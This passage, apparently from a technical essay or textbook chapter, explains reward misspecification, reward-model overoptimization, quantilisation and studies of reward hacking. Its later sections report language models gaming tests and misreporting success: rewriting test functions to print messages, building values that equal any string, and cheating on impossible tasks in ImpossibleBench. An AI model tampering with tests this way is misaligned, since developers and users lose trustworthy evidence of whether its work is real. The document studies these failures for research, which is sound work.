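All these results assume that the learner knows how people's choices relate to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, the procedure, biases included, that turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

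A man who runs for the bus every morning and misses it may want to catch it but judge time badly. He may also want to miss it and judge time well, or want nothing and run anyway. The last explanation shows why any reward fits any behaviour, because a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed behaviour is compatible with every reward. Watching the man in other situations doesn't resolve the ambiguity, which remains even though Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what he would do in every situation.

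It can also lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann, drawing on earlier work on corrupted rewards, note that whatever policy an agent follows on the man's behalf, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward that fits his behaviour.

Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, and here one might hope that "he wants the bus and is often late" would win. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations come out close to the shortest possible:

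- The person has no preferences and a planner that outputs the observed behaviour.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person loses a point for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Adding two minus signs to any sensible explanation of a person's behavior produces another of almost the same length, in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans as badly as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, since they must account for details such as why irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They proved their claims about the short explanations for any reasonable programming language, but support this conjecture with evidence from psychology.

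They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which it can't get from observation alone. People routinely agree about each other's aims and errors, so they must share some of these assumptions. A reward that looks faulty raises the same difficulty. A careful designer may have wanted what it rewards, or a careless one may have wanted something else. To choose between these explanations, a learner needs some view of how designers go wrong.

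### The stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes an agent that treats the reward it receives as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets that reward in the setting the designer wrote it for.

In one example, Alice, an engineer, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where it can. She writes its reward expecting it to meet only grass and dirt. After release, the robot meets lava. If it takes the reward literally, it finds no penalty for lava and drives through. But a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's training maps, so her choice of reward gives no evidence that she is indifferent to lava.

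To turn this into a calculation, write φ(τ) for a list of counts that describe an attempt τ, such as the number of steps on grass. A reward is a list of weights, one per count, and w · φ(τ) is the weighted total. Let w be the weights Alice really has in mind, v the weights she wrote down, and M the training environment. The model of the designer is

P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β × E[w · φ(τ)])

where the average E is over the attempts a robot would make in M if it optimised v. In words, Alice is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces on her training maps is good by her true standard. The number β expresses how good she is at writing rewards. At β = 0 she writes them at random, and as β grows she almost always finds the best one.

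Bayes' rule then turns the formula round:

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̄(v)) / Z(w)

Here φ̄(v) is the average list of counts that v produces in training, and Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written. Dividing by Z(w) prevents a candidate purpose from gaining credit just because it gives every behaviour a high total. Z(w) is the hard part to compute, since each possible reward requires solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. In one, the robot samples a limited number of rewards. In the other, it works out how it would behave in training under v, then treats that behaviour as β demonstrations from an expert.

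The training maps contain no lava, so the lava count is 0 whatever reward Alice writes. The lava weight in w is therefore always multiplied by 0 and drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the robot initially assigned equal probability to lava being worth −10, 0 or +10 per step, it still does after reading her reward.

Suppose reaching the target adds 20 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. The short route takes five steps, two on lava, and the long route takes nine on dirt.

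| Lava weight | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −5 | 11 |
| 0 | 15 | 11 |
| +10 | 35 | 11 |
| Average | 15 | 11 |

A robot that plans with the average reward still drives through the lava, because averaging discards its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore added risk-averse planning, in which the robot samples possible purposes and picks the route that does best under the least favourable one. Here, that is the long route. Shifting every count by a constant can change which route has the better worst case, so the choice of zero point matters. In their preliminary tests, measuring counts relative to their training average worked best.

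"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on simulated grids. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and 5 percent of each test map was lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. In another version, two sensors agreed about every kind of ground in training, but in testing the first classified lava as grass and the second classified it as the target. When the reward relied on the second sensor, the literal robot headed for the lava, while the robot using inverse reward design went to the target that both sensors recognised. Inverse reward design still did better when the robots had only 50 raw measurements per square and no label for lava. Both kinds of robot did much worse when the reward relied on a classifier that sometimes mistook lava for the target.

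### When the model of the designer is wrong

Inverse reward design assumes that designers write rewards that work well in training. This assumption fails for OpenAI's boat, because the lagoon where it circled was on the training course. An agent that applied the method to the game's score and the real course would infer from its own circling that the developers wanted circling, and a higher β would strengthen that inference. It would avoid the error only if it were given the race the developers had imagined. Mechergui and Sreedharan's supervisor, who mixed up two switches, would mislead the agent in the same way.

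The method can also fail if the robot is wrong about what else the designer could have written, because Z(w) depends on those alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies this kind of error. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye and she never noticed the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes she compared both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

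Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across grids, and gave the robot wrong ideas about which routes the person could choose from. The median harm was zero for every class of error, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't shift enough to change its best policy. If the person would choose the same route from the real options as from the ones the robot imagines, and the robot is as likely to imagine extra options as to miss real ones, the effects cancel on average. The worst results came when the robot missed some of the person's real options and also imagined a better one that the person didn't have. The person's choice could then look like the worst available, and the robot came to believe the opposite of the truth. The experiments tested only demonstrations, though Freedman and colleagues point out that a written reward also has an unstated set of alternatives.

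Designers' mistakes may also follow a pattern. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that rewards often mix what people want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it. For example, a chess program may get points for capturing pieces because captures help it win. An agent that read those points as evidence of purpose could conclude that its designer cares about captures for their own sake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't cover systematic errors, and that the true reward has to be among the candidates the robot considers. They also note that risk-averse planning can't tell good surprises from bad ones, so a robot that avoids everything new will also avoid a pot of gold. They suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

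### How people complete a contract

Lawyers and economists have long studied instructions that leave things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward to a contract between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. A complete contract would fix the agent's pay for every action in every situation. Real contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee every situation, and writing terms for the foreseeable ones takes time and money. The parties also omit terms that a court couldn't verify, or leave a matter open because they plan to renegotiate when they know more. Rewards are incomplete for similar reasons. Designers overlook cases, save effort, lack methods for training on what they really want, and expect to revise the reward later.

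Even a simple contract leaves a lot unsaid. When a seller promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, the parties don't mean that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. The room was empty during training, but now a vase stands in the way, and the robot knocks it over because the reward has no term for vases. A person hired to do the same job, paid for each box and told nothing about vases, would walk around the vase.

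She does so because her contract includes implied terms, which come from law and custom and which she can roughly work out. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose the job or a good reference, or feel ashamed. A fixed rule such as "never break anything" wouldn't reproduce her judgement. Most people would forgive a broken vase if the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, but not if those patients believe that breaking this particular vase would anger the gods and slow their recovery.

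To fill gaps in this way, an AI system would have to predict which actions a community would condemn and treat that condemnation as a reason to avoid them. Language models have learned much of the ability to predict condemnation from text, and telling a learner what the boxes are for improves its predictions further. Neither the text nor the explanation guarantees that the learner will treat condemnation as a reason to avoid an action. In people, that depends on penalties and on feelings such as guilt.

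Contract theory can also guide the design of the written part. Economists have shown that a strong incentive for the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. A school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores, which would encourage them to teach to the test. By the same reasoning, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers might need to make a self-driving car's reward for speed weaker than they could, so that less reliable rewards for cooperating with other drivers still have an effect. They also suggest rewarding a system for the wider results of its work. For example, the reward for a program that tags photographs for a social network might fall when the network gets bad publicity, which would penalize an offensive tag that a narrower reward missed.

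They acknowledge a weak point in the comparison, which is that designers set an AI agent's goal, while a hired mover has wants of her own before anyone offers her a contract. They answer that a conflict of interest still arises whenever the stated reward differs from what people value, because the agent will do what scores well under the reward. This assumes that the agent pursues its reward.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

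Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes that assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reinforcement learning will not, in general, produce agents whose main aim is reward. Such a "reward optimizer" would reliably prefer getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. The argument covers policy-gradient methods that don't use a learned model of the environment to plan.

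In the policy-gradient formula, the reward determines how strongly an update favours the actions that came before it. In Turner's example, a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever in the network recognised the trash and moved the arm, even if the network doesn't represent the button. If the robot later learns what the button does, it still has no trained habit of seeking button presses. It may even have a reason not to press the button itself, since doing so would strengthen button-pressing and turn it into a robot that no longer puts trash away.

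Training favours policies that earn a lot of reward. Turner argues that this includes policies that aim at anything that always accompanied reward, as much as policies that aim at reward itself. If the robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favours aiming for red objects as strongly as aiming for reward. Reward is one more aim that fits the scores, like the finish line and the buoy in the Bayesian example. Turner adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people mostly want other things.

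He also considers mathematical proofs that some learning algorithms end up with the reward-maximising policy. The proofs assume, roughly, that the learner explores everything that matters. A real agent that tried every available action would soon destroy itself, so he thinks the proofs are little evidence of what real agents will pursue.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments below the essay. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so training should eventually select for reward-seeking. Limited exploration would preserve task completion as the system's goal only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. He also thought the comparison with people was weak evidence, because much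 besides reward-seeking seems to shape human desires.

Steve Byrnes, another researcher, answered that early experience can determine what an agent wants before reward and task completion diverge. If the two go together in the first examples, the agent may come to want the task, the reward or both. An agent that wants the task and understands its own training might avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Lukas Finnveden found this plausible where reward and task completion agree almost perfectly except in rare, extreme cases, such as when the AI seizes control of the reward. He found it less plausible where small differences are everywhere. For example, an AI that learns from human ratings might almost always do slightly better by thinking about what the rater will like.

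Suppose a chatbot that tries to help earns an average rating of 0.97 and one that tries to please its raters earns 0.98. The gap is too small to notice in any single conversation, but it consistently favours pleasing raters throughout training. Byrnes replied that other pressures can push the other way, such as methods that penalise complicated solutions. So the disagreement depends largely on how often the rewarded behaviour differs from the intended task during training, and on what the learner understands by the time it does.

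Language models change the second of these. Turner had assumed that an agent would learn to handle trash long before it had any notion of reward. A language model has read about reward, and about AI systems that chase it, before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. Turner has since said he considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it unprompted.

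He also separates it from most of what people call reward hacking. A model that writes the expected answers into its code may be aiming to pass the unit tests, not to get reward. A respondent to his follow-up post, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, accepts much of this and doubts that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, would short-circuit its own reward if it could. But the respondent points out that what such models treat as "the task" is closer to the reward than to what people intended, and can include tampering with the tests. If that tendency grew, the respondent expects dangers similar to those of a system that wanted reward for its own sake.

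## When to stop training, and when a system should stop working

A chatbot that gets a hundredth of a point in each conversation for pleasing its raters keeps getting it for as long as training lasts. The length of training therefore affects what a learner becomes, and developers choose it separately from the reward. They also decide when a single attempt ends and whether a trained system may give up on a job it can't do.

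### How far a model has moved

Researchers often measure how much training a model has had by how far its behaviour has moved from the starting model's. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. If the starting model π₀ produces output x with probability π₀(x), and the trained model π produces it with probability π(x), then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₓ π(x) × log[π(x) / π₀(x)]

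Suppose the starting model opens half its answers with an apology, the trained model opens 90 percent of them that way, and nothing else differs. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 *nats* (the unit when the logarithms are natural). Two models that behave identically have a divergence of zero. The divergence is infinite if the trained model produces something that the starting model never would. It measures change, good or bad, so going from 50 to 90 percent would still give 0.37 if the opening were an insult.

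A developer can also move away from the starting model without any further training. In *best-of-n sampling*, the model writes n answers, a reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. To find the divergence, rank all possible answers by score, and let u be the fraction that a given answer beats. Selection multiplies that answer's probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹, because the model has n chances to write it and the other n − 1 answers must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives

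KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Ten samples give a divergence of 1.4 nats and 1,000 samples give 5.9, so each further nat takes many more samples than the last.

### The rise and fall of the real reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the real reward changes as a model is optimised further against a proxy. Asking people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies on 90 percent of those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and recorded the gold score along the way.

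With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score R:

- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly the gold score improves, and β how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the improvement. Both depend on the proxy and on the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to n = 60,000. They doubt that the reinforcement-learning formula holds near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

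Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α / 2β, where R = α² / 4β

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = βd

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats or about 147 samples. Beyond that point the proxy score keeps rising, but the gold score falls to 0.75 at d = 3, which takes about 22,000 samples. At d = 4, after about 24 million samples, the gold score is back at zero, and the developer would do just as well by taking the first answer the model writes.

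The same values put the reinforcement-learning peak at d = 20. Each method has its own α and β, so the positions of the two peaks aren't comparable, but it is useful to compare how sensitive they are to β. If β were 0.3 instead of 0.25, the best-of-n peak would move from 2 to 1.7, while the reinforcement-learning peak would move from 20 to 10. A developer who estimates β slightly wrong could therefore train far past the peak with reinforcement learning.

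Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach a given gold score, so a safe KL limit found with one method doesn't apply to the other.

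These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, and their specific numbers are out of date. The same rise and fall has since appeared in methods that adjust a policy directly from people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to results from such methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for either formula.

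Outside such an experiment, a developer has no gold model. To find the peak, they have to measure the real result at several points during the run, usually by paying people to judge samples. Those people may miss the same faults as the original labellers.

### How much optimisation the data can support

A proxy trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more. In their model, the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the data carry information about roughly 2pM answers that are relevant to the prompt. The best of N normal draws is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Even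 a perfect use of the data therefore can't beat a limit of this form, and the KL budget K imposes a similar one:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget should grow with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks optimizing for the proxy's errors. Because of the logarithm, even a large increase in data adds little safety. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by 37 percent.

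They tested the prediction over that range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0 percent, which is too close to √(log M) to tell which fits better, although √(log M) did fit better for the larger proxies with error-free labels.

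The result shows how the best achievable score grows with data, but not when to stop a particular run, because the researchers found each peak by consulting the gold model. Nobody observes p directly. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

### Stopping before any plausible purpose suffers

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues looked for a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring the true reward during training. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The researchers trained agents on proxy rewards in thousands of small simulated environments, such as grids and branching trees. In 19.3 percent of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

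Their explanation uses the geometric picture behind the hackability theorem, in which each policy is a point whose coordinates are the discounted frequencies of its actions. Training starts by moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the proxy is roughly right, this also raises the true reward. Eventually the policy reaches a boundary, for instance because it has stopped taking some action and can't take it less often. It then has to slide along the boundary, and the new direction may lower the true reward even though the proxy keeps rising.

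Suppose the developer knows that the true reward's steepest direction lies within an angle θ of the proxy's. Training should then stop once the proxy gains less than sin θ times its maximum rate per unit of change in behaviour, because going further could lower the true reward. To see why, let φ be the angle between the policy's direction of movement and the proxy's steepest direction. The proxy rises at cos φ times its maximum rate, and in the worst case the true reward's steepest direction is at an angle of φ + θ to the movement. The true reward starts to fall when φ + θ passes 90 degrees, which is when cos φ drops below sin θ. Training would therefore stop when the proxy's rate of gain falls to 50 percent of its maximum if θ is 30 degrees, or to 9 percent if θ is 5 degrees.

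The rule prevented a fall in the true reward in every experiment. It also lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as any reward within θ might fall, even if most of them would still improve. A developer might accept that loss where a fall in the true reward would be disastrous.

But the developer must know θ. In these simulations the researchers had generated both rewards, so they could calculate the angle. If the developer underestimates it, the guarantee no longer holds. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgements of the true reward, but this brings back the effort that the rule was supposed to save. The rule also requires the frequencies of the policy's actions, and they acknowledge that estimating these can take a lot of work and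 give noisy results.

### Charging for distance

Developers of language models more often subtract a penalty from the reward and let the policy settle where the two balance. If U is the proxy reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty, training maximises

E[U] − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

In Gao and colleagues' runs, this penalty worked much like early stopping. The gold score levelled off sooner, but at any given divergence it was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds, choosing λ amounts to choosing a stopping point without seeing how the gold score changes during training.

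The penalty also relies on an assumption about how rare extreme errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) wrote the proxy as the true value plus an error and asked how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

Suppose errors are heavy-tailed, with a 1/t² chance of exceeding t. A new policy behaves like the starting model except that one in 1,000 of its answers has an error above 10,000. This adds at least 10 to the average reward. The starting model gave such answers once in 100 million, so the divergence is about 0.001 × log(100,000), or roughly 0.01 nats. With errors above a million, one answer in 100,000 gives at least the same gain for less than 0.0002 nats. The average reward can therefore rise without limit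 at almost no penalty, while nearly all the policy's answers remain as good or bad as before.

If the chance of an error above t is instead e⁻ᵗ, which is light-tailed, the once-in-1,000 policy has a KL divergence of about 10 nats, roughly a thousand times more than before. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, a weak enough penalty allows an arbitrarily high true value.

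Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models by scoring random strings of text and answers from a chat model, and by searching for inputs with extreme scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. In one calculation, a policy that used the highest-scoring input they found in 1 percent of its answers would have had a divergence of more than 13 nats and gained less than 0.03 in average reward. This is reassuring about those two models, but a light-tailed reward only suggests a light-tailed error. Kwa and colleagues also think real errors probably aren't independent of true quality. To be certain, a developer would have to know the true value of answers so rare that ordinary sampling never produces them.

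A reward with an upper limit, such as a pass-or-fail test, rules out this failure because no single answer can get an enormous score. But a program that cheats the test can still score as high as a correct one.

### Choosing from the top without taking the maximum

Jessica Taylor proposed a different kind of limit, *quantilisation*, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top few percent. It looks for a good action but not necessarily the top-ranked one, which may rank highest only because the utility function leaves something out.

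A quantiliser that picks at random from the top tenth of actions makes any action at most ten times as likely as it is in the ordinary distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times as large, however harm is measured. If people take some disastrous action once in a million decisions, the quantiliser takes it at most once in 100,000. For the top hundredth, the factor is 100. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, since it multiplies an action's probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹, which is never greater than n.

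The guarantee weakens over a series of decisions. Ten choices in a row, each from the top tenth of actions, can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as before. MIRI notes that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

The guarantee depends above all on how often actions drawn from the ordinary distribution cause harm. A developer might use the starting language model as that distribution, but that model may already cheat so often that cheating up to ten times as often would be unacceptable.

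### Cheating that fades and returns

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) found that models tried to cheat from the first step of reinforcement learning. They trained two small language models, with about 3 and 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing every test. The researchers also let the models rewrite the function that ran the tests, but did not prompt them to do so.

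Training went through three phases. For roughly the first 10 steps, the models rewrote the tests in many attempts but failed because their own programs couldn't pass the new tests. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly left the tests alone and tried to solve the problems, with little success. After that they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with statements that only printed a message. Every program then passed, and cheating became the most common behavior. The pattern appeared in both models with each of five random seeds.

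A developer who inspected the model at step 20 would find mostly honest work and might conclude that training had removed the cheating. They would have reason to doubt this if they had a record of the attempts to cheat in the first 10 steps, including the failed ones. A log based on scores could miss those, since a failed rewrite earns little reward.

The better warning sign in the middle phase is how rarely honest solutions earn the full reward. Wu and Tang tested this by limiting how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and cheating returned sooner when the limit was lower. When they used easier problems instead, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them and never relapsed. The smaller model solved fewer and still relapsed. So an inspector at step 20 who checked both whether the model was cheating and how often honest solutions earned the full reward would have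 had reason to expect a relapse.

Stopping at step 20 would have avoided the relapse, but it would have left the developer with a model that solved few problems and seemed worth training further. A curve fitted to the first 25 steps could not have shown when the relapse would come, because the successful strategy had not yet appeared. The runs included a weak KL penalty, with a strength of 0.001, which didn't prevent the relapse.

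By the end of training, the larger model cheated on 99.9 percent of test problems when it could edit the tests. When it couldn't edit them, it solved 1.2 percent of the problems, while the same model trained without editing permission solved 15.2 percent. The researchers then reduced the reward for attempts in which the model's internal activations resembled those for sentences about taking shortcuts, which lowered the cheating rate to 24.9 percent. A simpler penalty, based on another language model's judgement of whether an attempt exploited the evaluator, lowered it to 31.6 percent.

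Wu and Tang deliberately allowed the learner to edit tests so that cheating would be easy to observe, and they don't claim that production systems work this way. They reproduced the cheating and the remedy with newer models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, but did not repeat the analysis of phases. It is unknown whether large models go through the same three phases. Either way, a single clean inspection is weak evidence if the learner can still cheat and has little to gain from honest work.

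### When an attempt ends

A time limit can decide which behaviour scores best, even when the rewards stay the same. Suppose a racing boat earns 1,000 points for finishing, which takes 60 seconds and ends its race, while a boat that circles among reappearing targets earns 10 points a second. Finishing scores higher with a 90-second limit, because circling earns only 900 points, but circling scores higher with a 120-second limit, because it earns 1,200.

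Ending an attempt when the system fails can give it a reason to fail. A walking robot might lose a point per step and earn 20 points for reaching a door 50 steps away, with the attempt ending if it falls. A robot that reaches the door scores −30, while one that falls on its first step scores −1. The designer can fix this by penalising falls heavily, or by deducting a point for every step up to a fixed limit of 100, whether or not the robot has fallen, so that an immediate fall scores −100. If the robot earned a point per step instead, ending the attempt on a fall would make sense, but the robot would have a reason to avoid the door, because reaching it also ends the attempt.

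Discounting later rewards has some of the effect of a time limit. Karwowski and colleagues found that true reward fell less for short-sighted agents. Discounting wouldn't help the boat, because the reward for hitting targets comes sooner than the reward for reaching the finish line.

For a language model, the limit is often a number of tokens. Suppose careful reasoning takes 6,000 tokens and solves a problem 90 percent of the time, while a quick guess takes 100 tokens and is right 20 percent of the time. If unfinished answers score 0, training favours the guess when the limit is 4,000 tokens and careful reasoning when it is 8,000. A developer who sets the limit to save money may not notice that it also changes which behaviour is rewarded.

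### Jobs that cannot be finished

Once a system is at work, its user may want it to stop and say that a job is impossible, or that the instructions conflict. A criterion that counts only completed jobs gives the same zero for this report as for a useless answer. Cheating might earn a full mark, so on an impossible job it never scores worse than honesty and sometimes scores better. (Marking schemes that give nothing for "I don't know" favour guessing for the same reason.)

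*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often language models cheat on such jobs. The researchers took programming tasks from existing benchmarks and changed the unit tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. A program that follows the instructions must fail, so any pass counts as cheating. In the *one-off* version, a single test requires a wrong result. In the *conflicting* version, two tests require incompatible results. The researchers made 349 tasks from repairs to real software projects and 103 from shorter programming problems.

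In the main experiments, the models were told to stop and explain the problem if a test was faulty, and not to edit the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 still cheated on 76 percent of the one-off software repairs and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 percent of the one-off short problems. Some models edited the tests. One GPT-5 solution created a value that tested as equal to any text it was compared with, and a program by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 counted how often the test had called it and changed its answer on the second call.

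The wording of the instructions had a large effect on the short problems. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 were told to follow the specification and pass all tests, and both cheated on more than 85 percent of the tasks where the two conflicted. Both stayed above 85 percent without the instruction to pass the tests. When they were told to stop at a faulty test, explain it, and not contort the code to pass, GPT-5's rate fell to 1 percent and o3's to 33 percent. The wording made much less difference on the software repairs, where GPT-5 cheated on 66 percent of the conflicting tasks with looser instructions and 54 percent with the strict ones.

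One reason may be that the procedure gave the models no way to act on the instruction to stop. They had to work through a fixed number of turns, and after each failed submission they received a list of the failed tests. On average across the eight models, allowing repeated submissions raised honest success on the original repairs from 80 to 83 percent and cheating on the conflicting versions from 33 to 38 percent.

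Zhong and colleagues then let the models end the job by submitting a phrase that asked for human intervention. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting repairs fell from 54 to 9 percent, and o3's fell from 49 to 12 percent. Both models cheated less even though they earned no reward for using the phrase. Performance on the original tasks dropped only slightly. The experiment can't show whether cheating fell because the models were more willing to report problems or because ending the run early gave them fewer chances to cheat.

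The exit had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model that cheated mainly by editing the tests. Making the test files read-only worked well against this, though other ways of cheating remained. Hiding the tests from the models brought successful cheating close to zero but also reduced honest success on the original tasks.

All eight models date from 2025, so these rates don't describe later ones. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.1 also includes impossible tasks, but Zhong and colleagues point out that it doesn't disclose how the company built or scored them.

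A developer who wants training to reinforce honest reports also has to decide how much reward to give them. Suppose a completed job earns 1, and a checker catches a cheat with probability c and gives it 0. A cheat that passes the tests then earns 1 − c on average, so an honest report has to earn more than that to be the better choice. Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models as checkers, which caught 86 to 89 percent of successful cheats on the short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the software repairs. At the lowest of these rates, an honest report would have to earn more than about 0.14 on the short problems and 0.58 on the repairs.

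Too much credit for a report makes a system give up too often. If a report earns 0.58, a system that maximises its score will abandon any job it has less than a 58 percent chance of completing honestly, including many it could have finished. The developer can give less credit if proven cheating is penalised. With c = 0.6 and a penalty of 1 point, a cheat earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so a report scores better even if it earns nothing. The developer then has to keep false accusations rare, because honest work wrongly flagged as cheating would receive the same penalty.

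## Studies of people and programs designing rewards

A developer can calculate the reward an honest report should get from a few estimates. Researchers who build reinforcement-learning systems rarely set rewards this way. Most pick numbers, train a system, watch what it does and adjust the numbers.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They included every such paper they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from venues that specialise in autonomous driving. They studied ten of the papers closely, mostly by writing to the authors. Eight groups of authors explained how they had arrived at their reward, and all eight had started with a weighted sum of terms, then changed the weights or the terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

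Only one of the ten papers gave the reward, the discount, the conditions that end an attempt and the length of a time step, all of which are needed to describe the problem fully. A reader can't tell from the reward formula alone what the car was trained to do.

People also design rewards by trial and error outside driving. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, report a survey of 24 experts in reinforcement learning, 92 percent of whom had designed their most recent reward this way.

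Many of the driving reward functions also rewarded how the car drove instead of the results. In 13 of the 19 papers, the car earned points for things like staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. These are usually good ideas, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of these 13 papers were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of the eight separated such hints from the reward for good driving or discussed whether the hints were safe, as hints added through potential-based shaping would have been.

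Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in some cases. If a designer watches a trained car and realises that the reward left out something they care about, such as passengers' comfort, it makes sense to change the reward. Trial and error may also explain why the review found no loophole as blatant as the one in CoastRunners, since a designer who saw a car driving in circles would have changed the reward before publishing. The method is less likely to catch a fault that rarely shows up in test drives.

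### A crash, a parked car and a safe arrival

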